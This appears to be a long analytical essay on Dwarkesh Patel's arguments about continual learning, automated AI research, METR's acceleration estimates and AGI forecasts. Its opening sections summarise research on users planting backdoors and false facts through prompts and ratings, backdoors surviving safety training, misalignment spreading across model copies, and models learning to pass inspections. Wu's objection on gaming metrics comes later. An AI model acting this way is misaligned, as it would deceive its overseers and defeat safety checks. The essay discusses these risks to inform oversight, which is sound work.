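*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tries to identify the individual training examples that weaken a model's safeguards. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on examples that changed the weights by a moderate amount left the safeguards about as robust as before. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose from a fixed public dataset. A lab learning from its users would have to filter millions of new sessions a day, some of them from people trying to get past the filter.

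Models could also learn bad habits from their work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, compares an agent to people who may become less honest or more manipulative when their jobs reward them for billable hours or sales. It suggests giving a model a little training in its intended character every day before it returns to work. Patel likewise compares the problem to raising children. Parents hope their children have enough common sense and decency to encounter strange ideas without adopting them. But copies of a model that share memories or weights could all acquire the same bad goal, whereas a parent's mistake affects one child. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that Anthropic's report on Mythos was the only AI company report on a particular model to explicitly discuss that danger.

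Users could also do harm deliberately. Patel asks how labs would stop them from planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in certain circumstances. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that one user with no special access could change a model for everybody through prompts and ordinary approval ratings. They planted false facts and fake financial news, and made the model more likely to write insecure code. Such changes may be difficult to remove. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recounts earlier experiments which found that backdoors can survive later safety training. The paper adds that a merged model inherits traits from several parent models and that these traits may interact, which would make it harder to trace a fault to the customer it came from.

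### Monthly inspections

Because of these problems, Patel thinks it would be unwise to write safety rules into law now. If the government wants to test models, he would have it inspect the companies every month or quarter instead of concentrating on tests before release. The interval matters in the CodeBot example, where inspectors would find a refusal rate of 96 per cent after a month and 90 per cent after a quarter.

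What inspectors may examine matters at least as much. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied misalignment that stays hidden until a model's next update. They concluded that a model can't be certified from its answers to questions alone, and that an inspector must examine the weights, the rule for updating them or the model's behaviour after an update. Oxford AIGI suggests that labs keep detailed logs of what a model learns and retest it automatically when it moves too far from the version that passed. The logs would help with Patel's backdoors, but a model that learns from everything it sees can also learn from the tests and become better at passing them.

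In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to measure how a system's abilities and tendencies change with experience, as well as what it can do at release. An evaluator could put a model through months of simulated work and test it along the way. But months of real work contain long chains of cause and effect that are hard to invent, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out.

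Keeping the weights fixed also has risks. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed system becomes less safe as the world changes, and that a system that can learn could adapt to new safety rules without being rebuilt. This is a good reason to update models, but labs can keep doing that by releasing new versions, with tests in between.

Patel's argument counts against a law that provides for only one test, before release. It is weaker as a reason to delay regulation altogether, because a law could require a new test whenever a model had changed by more than a set amount. Regular inspections would need to supplement checks before release. If quarterly inspections were the only check, a company could release a new model the day after one, and the public might use it for three months before the next.

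## Why he now expects superintelligence by 2030

In December 2025 Patel rejected one way around his argument about learning. Some people expected the labs to automate AI research first, then have a huge number of automated researchers work out continual learning. People had been trying to build AGI for most of a century, and he doubted that AIs without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability, however many of them there were.

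By 13 November 2026, Patel had changed his mind. He wrote that AI as good as the best human researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects this AI to make so much progress in a single year that superintelligence will follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. In "From AGI to Superintelligence", part II of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise predicted that automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. But Aschenbrenner started from AGI, whereas Patel starts from models that are good at research and still bad at most other jobs.

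Daniel Kokotajlo had made much the same case in a June 2025 comment on Patel's essay. He agreed that the lack of continual learning was important, but not that solving it would take so long. He argued that once AI could do a lab's programming, research would speed up, and an invention that seemed years away at the ordinary pace might arrive within months. In December, when Patel estimated that human-level continual learning would take five to ten years, Kokotajlo still expected automated research to shorten that time, since ten years of research would take two if it went five times as fast.

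Models' poor learning on the job may also matter less in research than in editing, because researchers record much of what they find in code, experiment logs and the training recipe. A model can read all of these at the start of its next session.

### The argument from mathematics

Patel's new argument has five steps:

1. Models are best at work whose results a computer can check.
2. Much AI research is like this, because labs judge a new method by measuring what it does to a model.
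3. Models may therefore match the best AI researchers while they are still worse than people at most jobs.
4. Learning algorithms are general, so the methods these models discover will improve AI at other work too.
5. A lab with many such researchers could make several years' progress in one.

The measurements in step 2 are verifiable proxies, meaning a computer can check them and they stand in for a broader goal it can't check.

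Patel came to accept the first step because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026 they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though Patel wondered at first whether anyone had seriously tried those problems before. By the autumn an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow.

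In an essay that Patel calls great, Toby Ord wrote of the models behind these successes that there was "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that models had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures is useful to them mainly for the theories it may inspire, but an AI lab will use a method that trains better models even if nobody knows why it works.

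That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a model must ask deep questions to be useful, but a lab still has to choose which methods to try. Ideas in AI are also harder to test than formal proofs. A computer can check a proof conclusively with little computation, but an AI experiment uses expensive chips, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a future in which, for several years, AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. The forecast deliberately leaves out any feedback from automated AI research, so it doesn't contradict Patel. But it shows how much his argument depends on AI research being more like mathematics than office work.

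### Could someone have invented the transformer sooner?

Patel's main example comes from an unfinished blog post by Sholto Douglas, who thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years before they did.

An LSTM updates its running state one token at a time, so chips can't process a whole passage at once, and information from the beginning tends to fade before the end. Before 2017, many researchers had noticed that attention could help with both problems. The transformer uses attention without a running state.

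According to this account, the parts were already available, and somebody had to connect them and keep testing until the combination worked. Patel thinks models are unusually good at this because they were trained on the papers in every neighbouring field and don't get tired.

A rough calculation shows why such a search is attractive. Suppose a lab has 30 promising ideas and wants to test every combination of three:

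(30 × 29 × 28) / 6 = 4,060 combinations

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) estimates that training its smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Testing all 4,060 combinations at that size would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of Grok 4's training run. A lab could easily run that much computation today, and agents could write the code for each test.

The calculation assumes, with the benefit of hindsight, that the right three ideas are on the list. A lab may also reject a good idea because it tested the idea only at a small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which dividing a model into experts makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

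### How much faster are the labs going?

Patel also relies on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

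METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
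| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index covers only well-specified tasks, so a doubling there doesn't mean models are getting better at video editing twice as fast.

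METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that applies to the main estimate, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions don't justify raising the estimate. They do weaken METR's conclusion that no bottleneck was in sight, because Anthropic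 redacted that analysis too.

Anthropic's wording had been more cautious. In an August report, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the company might plausibly have passed that mark, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

At OpenAI the evidence is mostly about how much researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these figures for mid-August and early September:

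- The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Patel says the heaviest users had been at about $1,000 at the start of the summer.
- Agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June their total running time had been less than the staff's.

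Spending and running time measure inputs, so an agent that runs a useless experiment all night increases both. OpenAI also counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff. Experiments per person reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power by then. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI concluded that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, though probably by less than these measures suggested.

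Patel's remaining figure is from Anthropic, which reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That share grew very quickly, but even a large share need not make the work much faster. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger.

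Patel leaves Google DeepMind out of this part of his case. The company reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, so Anthropic's doubling may not be typical of the leading labs.

### Is AI the cause?

Karthik Tadepalli first published an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, then had second thoughts. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental computation relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

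He also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls on Slack, which reached 12 times in October 2026. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli had used a figure of 7 in his earlier article. He now finds it absurd because of what it implies about staffing. His numbers fit a rule in which making every researcher s times faster is worth as much as having s² times as many researchers, since people working in parallel get in each other's way. A lab would then rather lose this share of its staff than lose its AI:

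1 − 1/s²

When s is 7, the share is 48/49, or 98 per cent. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the newest models. That makes s about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving.

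By Tadepalli's calculation, if each researcher works about 1.3 times as fast, overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying the higher figure by 1.24 to account for extra experiments gives about 1.4, which matches METR's result for all developers but is well below its 1.9 for Anthropic. He accepts that AI's true contribution was probably somewhat higher.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had arrived at a larger number in July. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and every economic model Kwa (2026) tried implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. His result assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful for code that agents write, and he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

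Tadepalli adds that Google's Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn, although Google's automation results looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If automated research were already determining which lab leads, a lab with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is reasonable evidence against a runaway lead, but weaker evidence against Patel's forecast, which doesn't require one lab to win.

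### Cindy Wu on defining the target

Patel's argument also depends on metrics that can guide automated researchers towards general intelligence. Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define such a metric before a model can improve on it. Once a metric becomes a target, a system often finds ways to raise its score without getting better at the work. Wu wrote that turning vague goals into targets a model can't game is "most of the game of making AGI". She accused Patel of skipping this difficulty by assuming AI would also automate the data.

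Max Farrens, Patel's general manager, raised the objection in the follow-up episode. Patel answered that several good measures already exist. In pretraining, a lab can use the loss on text kept out of the training data. It can also measure how long a model takes to master a video game it has never seen, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or test whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

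These tests differ greatly in usefulness. A lab can check the loss throughout a training run, while the relativity test needs a separately trained model for every attempt, and little text survives from before 1700 compared with a typical pretraining dataset. The video game test is the most relevant to Patel's earlier essays because it measures how quickly a model learns something new.

Loss is the easiest to check, but a change in it can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is another name for loss, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156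 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling 2 per cent a year to falling 14 per cent.

This looks like the acceleration Patel describes, on the measure he recommends. But gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model it released around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. Later models then took advantage of computing power the company hadn't yet used. This explanation fits the timing, and the curve doesn't rule it out. A lab can therefore verify that a model has improved without knowing whether automated research was the reason.

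### Who makes the data better?

Farrens said he still didn't understand Patel's answer to the second half of Wu's objection, about where the data would come from. Patel pointed to his experiment with Jerry Han. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold, a ratio of 3.24.

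The oldest collection in the experiment, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest ones draw on scrapes of the whole internet and filter them more cleverly. UltraFineWeb, for instance, was filtered by a small program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. The gains from data and design were also largely independent, and a simple sum of the two explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

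Patel argues that machine learning researchers made these improvements without being experts in what the pages were about. Greenblatt had told him that automated researchers could do much of the same work by training small models on different data and comparing the results. If so, heavy dependence on data would not prevent progress from being automated.

The experiment used small models, which have little room for what they learn, so careful filtering may help them more than it would help a frontier model. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data. If it doesn't expand the supply of text, the main source of pretraining progress could stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

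The answer also applies only to pretraining. Patel's June 2026 essay described hundreds of experts writing examples and marking schemes for a single skill, work that requires knowledge of the subject. A model won't learn what makes a good securities filing from better filtering of web pages. Wu's objection therefore remains mostly unanswered for reinforcement learning, unless automated researchers find a method that needs far fewer examples.

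### From AI research to other work

Tadepalli's most important objection is that the report concerns the automation of AI research, while sceptics mainly doubt that an automated researcher would soon produce AI that excels at everything else. This objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. Progress in other areas may depend on collecting data from the world, which takes time however clever the researcher is. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join that debate.

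Patel supports this step with earlier inventions that proved useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models became useful in many other fields. He also compares GPT-3 with GPT-6. Both have narrow abilities by human standards, but the later model is far better at nearly everything. He expects automated research to produce an improvement that large in one year, starting from something like GPT-7 or GPT-8.

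These examples show that a good algorithm can work in many fields. But labs still had to collect suitable data before each algorithm was useful in a new field. The agents that failed most freelance projects in July 2026 already used the transformer and had reasoning training. Patel's forecast therefore depends on automated researchers discovering an algorithm that needs less data, as well as algorithms that train existing models more cheaply.

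He also needs a much larger speed-up than anyone has measured. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so fitting that progress into a year means going about six times as fast, compared with METR's estimate of roughly twice. A simple model shows what it would take for the pace to keep rising. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If better software increases the amount of research AI can do in the same proportion, then:

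time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Because ideas become harder to find, progress speeds up only if r is above 1, and it slows down if r is below 1. Suppose the progress takes twelve doublings and the first takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Twelve doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 18.5 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6 years |
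| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.7 years |

Even with an r of 2, six years of progress would take 1.7 years. It would take about ten months if the switch from human to automated researchers also doubled the starting pace. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, whose supply better software can't increase so easily. Davidson notes that methods that help only in larger runs also reduce r when computation stops growing. He thinks this effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, and he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

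In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts much of what Patel says about research but rejects his conclusion. He predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. Agents can measure training speed and the cost of an answer directly, so they should get close to the best the chips allow. He thinks it reasonable to expect automated research on pretraining data and model designs in two to three years. But he expects this to make experiments easier and models cheaper without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

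The transformer's history can support either side. As Patel says, it was a new design made from existing ideas, and it led to abilities that few people expected. Yet labs have spent nine years improving it, and the models still don't learn on the job. Cheaper experiments would let researchers try many more designs, and Lambert gives no strong reason to think none of them could learn continually. But Patel can't point to a combination of known ideas that would do it.

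People who take automated research seriously still disagree widely about how likely this is. When Patel brought Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together in late November, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at about 20 per cent.

### What remains of the continual-learning argument

Patel hasn't changed his description of today's models. He still holds that they are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Companies still can't replace an experienced employee with GPT-6, and notes between sessions don't solve the problem. The reader who asked whether Patel had a real job also wrote that he wasn't seeing anything like the progress in the essay, and Patel largely agreed with him about the present.

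He no longer believes that the lack of continual learning must delay AGI for long. In 2025 he assumed that people would have to solve the problem at roughly the usual speed of research. He now expects automated researchers to solve it, because they only need to test a great many ideas against good measurements and don't need to learn like an employee. He therefore expects the crucial year of progress to happen inside the labs, not in jobs across the economy.

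Continual learning may be hard for automated researchers to work on because direct tests of it can take months. An automated researcher can find out overnight whether a new design lowers the loss of a small model. But Patel's video editor took six months to become good, so testing directly whether a model can do the same would also take six months, unless the lab can simulate the host, the audience and the episodes. Measuring how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar video game takes hours, but nobody yet knows whether a model that learns games quickly would also get better at a job.

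## What he forecast, and how the forecasts stand

Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is the latest in a series that began in 2023. By 5 December 2026 none of his deadlines had passed, but there was useful evidence about a few of the forecasts.

| Date | What he expected | Probability or date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Scaling, better algorithms and better hardware lead to AI that can automate most cognitive labour | 70% by 2040 | Open |
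| Early 2025 | AGI, in *The Scaling Era* | 60% by 2040 | Open |
| June 2025 | No agent that can reliably do a person's taxes by the end of 2026 | He would bet on it; no odds | Probably right, with under four weeks left |
| June 2025 | AI does his small business's taxes from start to finish | 50% by 2028 | Open; products now prepare returns for accountants |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 | Open; not yet true of GPT-6 |
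| June 2025 | Less than 25% of white-collar employment goes if progress stops | No date | Untestable, since progress continued |
| July 2025 | AGI raises economic growth by tens of per cent | After AGI | Open |
| December 2025 | Labs release something they call continual learning | "Probably" in 2026 | No clear case yet |
| December 2025 | Continual learning reaches the human level | 5 to 10 more years | Open |
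| December 2025 | Models earn hundreds of billions of dollars but haven't automated all knowledge work | By 2030 | Revenue is rising fast; he has since changed his mind about the rest |
| December 2025 | "Actual AGI", whose copies can merge what they learn | Within a decade or two | Open; he now expects it sooner |
| November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, possibly months | Open |
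| November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Open |

The 60 per cent figure comes from the closing part of *The Scaling Era*, which came out in March 2025, so it is older than his June bets. When a host of the Limitless Podcast quoted it that July and asked what had influenced it most, Patel accepted the figure and said he had considered what models still lacked and how often things take longer than people expect. He was discussing an estimate he had already published, although the podcast's summary presents it as a suggestion he made in the interview.

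### The nearest deadlines

Patel's tax forecast, which he dated to 2028, has the most detailed test. The AI has to do everything Douglas and Bricken described, from chasing invoices to filing the form, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he compared this ability to GPT-4's in language and pointed out that GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2. He placed the computer use of 2025 at the GPT-2 stage, so the same interval would have given 2029, and his date assumes slightly faster progress.

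Software companies now sell agents for part of this work. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) describes one that supposedly handles nearly every aspect of preparing a personal return. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that another gives tax professionals a better starting point for their own review. According to *Black Ore Unveils Robust Tax Automation for Small Firms* (O'Bannon, 2026), the largest American accounting firms have used Black Ore's autonomous tax preparation for three tax seasons. If so, they started before Patel made his forecast.

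These are mostly the vendors' own claims, and they concern preparing the return. A general manager would spend much of the week finding documents and getting answers from people, which is harder to automate. A fair trial would give an agent access to a small company's accounts and email, leave it alone for a week, and have an accountant compare the result with a manager's.

The prediction about a continual-learning product is harder to judge. Patel expected labs to release something they called continual learning, and he expected it to be real progress. It is easy to check what a lab calls its product, but people may disagree about whether it is real progress. Patel apparently didn't count existing memory features, since in August 2026 he was still writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast website about what would happen "once we have continual learning".

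His revenue forecast is doing well. If Anthropic grew for one more quarter at its latest pace, its annual revenue rate would rise from $68 billion to $100 billion, three years before 2030.

We will learn little about Patel's judgement just from whether his two even-odds bets come true by their deadlines. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. How far the actual dates fall from 2028 and 2032 would be more informative. If an AI first did the taxes in 2029, his estimate would look good, but it would not if that took until 2040.

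### What counts as AGI

Patel's forecasts refer to several different achievements:

- In 2023, AGI meant AI that could automate most cognitive labour, including the work of making smarter AI.
- In July 2025, he suggested defining it as the automation of all white-collar work, or perhaps 90 per cent of what people can do at a desk.
- In December 2025, it meant completely automating 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.
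- In November 2026, he forecast superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

The difference between 90 per cent of desk work and 95 per cent of jobs is larger than it looks. Suppose every office job consists of ten equal tasks, and a model can do nine of them in each job. The model might be AGI by the July 2025 definition because it can do 90 per cent of the work, but it would be far from meeting the December definition because it can't completely automate a single job.

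This makes it hard to interpret the fall from 70 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The earlier figure covers only AGI that comes from scaling, algorithms and hardware, so the chance of AGI by any route should be at least as high. But if the book used the stricter July 2025 definition, fewer systems would qualify. The 70 per cent was also rough. In the 2023 essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel assigned the remaining 30 per cent to the possibility that language models were a dead end, which left no probability for the Believer's case coming true in 2045.

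In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by 2032. In December he said it would take five to ten more years, or until roughly 2030 to 2035, which is consistent with that. His November 2026 forecast of superintelligence by 2030 would bring the 2032 date forward by at least two years, because an AI as good as the best video editors would presumably have to learn a channel's style as they do.

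His forecasts differ most clearly for 2030. In December 2025 he expected that by 2030 AI would not have automated all knowledge work and that he would be saying "we're not at AGI yet". In November 2026 he expected superintelligence by the same year. Both forecasts could technically come true if firms took time to put a superintelligence to work, but in December he had argued that real AGI would spread through firms very quickly. In his November essay, Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away.

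He always considered an early date possible. In June 2025 he called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible" and thought it worth preparing for. He has not given a probability for superintelligence by 2030, or updated his odds for 2040. If "expect" means a probability above 50 per cent for 2030, his probability of AGI by 2040 must be higher still, since an AI that matches the best experts in every field can also do most cognitive labour.

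Comparisons with other people's forecasts need the same care. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates the date when AI gains an ability from the dates when it changes the physical world, takes over AI research or leaves people unable to alter the outcome. Mowshowitz puts the chance of having an AI in 2027 that can fully automate AI research at somewhat under 50 per cent. That forecast can be compared with Patel's estimate that AI will match the best AI researchers in a couple of years, but not with his bet on taxes.

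In June 2025, Kokotajlo compared his forecasts with Patel's. He thought the tax test roughly matched his milestone of a superhuman programmer, which he expected in early 2028, so he and Patel nearly agreed on its timing. But he gave continual learning even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Greenblatt disputed Patel's reasons but shared his rough date of 2032 for the start of "things going crazy."

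### Moving the goalposts

In December 2025, Patel defended some changes to the definition of AGI on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He agreed that people who expect rapid progress are often right to accuse sceptics of changing the definition whenever a model meets it. But he wrote that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Models had since acquired general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples, and reasoning, each of which people had thought would be enough for AGI. Yet the labs were not earning trillions of dollars. He concluded that his old definition had been too narrow and that work required more than he had realised.

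Changing the test is a reasonable way to learn if the goal stays the same. Patel wants to know when AI can do people's jobs. Passing the Turing test, in which a model has to pass for a person in conversation, was supposed to be a sign of that. If a model passes and still can't do the jobs, the test was a poor sign, and there is nothing suspicious about dropping it.

But low revenue only discredits the old test if capable AI would have earned more by now. Suppose that Patel began 90 per cent sure that reasoning was enough for a model to do half of knowledge work. Suppose also that revenue would be disappointing 95 per cent of the time if reasoning wasn't enough, and 20 per cent of the time if it was, because companies are slow to adopt new tools. After seeing disappointing revenue, he should still be fairly confident that reasoning is enough:

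(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 65%

If slow adoption would hide a capable AI only 2 per cent of the time, the answer drops to 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much Patel's defence depends on his claim that companies would adopt real AGI quickly. Amodei, who expects slower adoption, should revise his standard for AGI less.

A further problem is that if nothing counts as AGI until it transforms the economy, Patel's forecast that AGI will do so can't fail. The economist Tyler Cowen regards OpenAI's o3 as AGI and expects AGI to add only about half a percentage point to economic growth. Patel told Limitless that he disagrees with both views and thinks they are connected, since someone who believes AGI has already arrived and sees an ordinary economy will naturally expect little from it. That may be true of Cowen, but under a definition that requires economic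 transformation, an ordinary economy would only show that AGI hadn't arrived.

He can avoid this by setting a test in advance and keeping to it. One example is his video editor test, which Patel described in June 2025 and applied to GPT-6 in November 2026, after models had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He said the model still failed. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* also states in advance that AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics while world economic growth stays below 10 per cent a year. Someone who holds that view isn't making excuses if they still hold it after a model proves a famous theorem and office work continues as before.

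Patel forecast less carefully in his December essay, where he predicted that by 2030 he would be saying that AGI also needed "X, Y, and Z". Until he says what those are, no result could prove him wrong, because he could blame any disappointment on something he hadn't yet identified. If models learn on the job and still can't do most jobs, he should count that against his 2025 argument that learning was the main thing missing.

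The same history is a reason for caution about his newest forecast. By his own account, people have repeatedly found the ability they thought would be enough for AGI, then discovered it wasn't. In November 2026 he treats automated AI research as enough. His reasons may be better this time, but in December 2025 he would have told readers to expect another missing piece.

### This decade or bust

In June 2025, Patel wrote that for AGI it was "either this decade or bust", then softened "bust" to a lower chance in each later year. Training computation was growing fourfold a year, which multiplies it by 1,024 in five years, and he expected that growth to end by 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones.

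The growth has to stop, if only because of its cost. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, its computation grows fourfold a year, and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. The cost then rises about 2.9-fold a year, reaching about $190 billion in 2030 and $36 trillion in 2035, roughly 30 per cent of the world's current annual output.

Patel also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution allows for early arrival and has a long tail of late dates, but the chance of arrival doesn't necessarily fall sharply after 2030. The table uses his median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job, seven years from mid-2025. About two-thirds of the probability lies between 3 and 16 years in the narrow version, and between 1.6 and 31 years in the wide version. Each figure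 in the table is the chance of arrival during that period if it hasn't happened before.

| Five years starting | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 34% | 41% |
| Mid-2030 | 51% | 31% |
| Mid-2035 | 48% | 25% |
| Mid-2040 | 44% | 21% |

In the narrow version, the chance rises after 2030. The wide version fits Patel's description of his own distributions as "super wide", but even then the chance falls by only a quarter between the first two periods. If we start from 2025 and don't assume that AGI is late, the wide version gives 41 per cent for the first five years and 18 per cent for the next five, while the narrow version gives 34 per cent for each. The collapse he describes therefore depends mainly on the limit to computation.

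AI progress depends less on that limit than he assumed. Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in September 2026, though xAI had released the model in July 2025, and the most impressive AI results in mathematics came after that release. Labs may have kept larger runs secret, and they have certainly used more computation for experiments and for the reasoning that models generate before they answer.

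Automated research could weaken the argument further by speeding up progress in algorithms enough to offset slower growth in computation. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and computation grows fourfold, the combined improvement is 12-fold a year. If growth in computation falls to 1.5-fold after 2030, the combined improvement falls to 4.5-fold. But if automated researchers fit two years of algorithmic progress into one, algorithms improve ninefold and the total is 13.5-fold, slightly more than before the slowdown.

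That calculation assumes that researchers can double their pace without more chips. If Tadepalli is right about how much experimental computation matters, the shortages that stop training runs from growing would also slow automated researchers. Automated researchers would help most if they arrived before 2030, while labs were still adding computing power quickly. This would put even more of the probability into this decade.

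Erdil's current odds have roughly the shape that Patel described. He gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and according to Patel, his median for full automation is 2040. If those were the same event, he would be assigning about 10 percentage points a year until the end of 2028 and fewer than 3 a year after that. They aren't quite the same, since full automation also needs robots, which alone would push some of his probability into later years.

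## How his views shaped his questions to guests

Patel often works out the ideas for his essays in conversation. He raises a doubt with a guest, then later accepts or disputes the guest's reply in an essay. Readers can follow several of these exchanges in the transcripts, although a question that resembles a later essay may only show that he was already thinking about the subject.

### Data and discoveries

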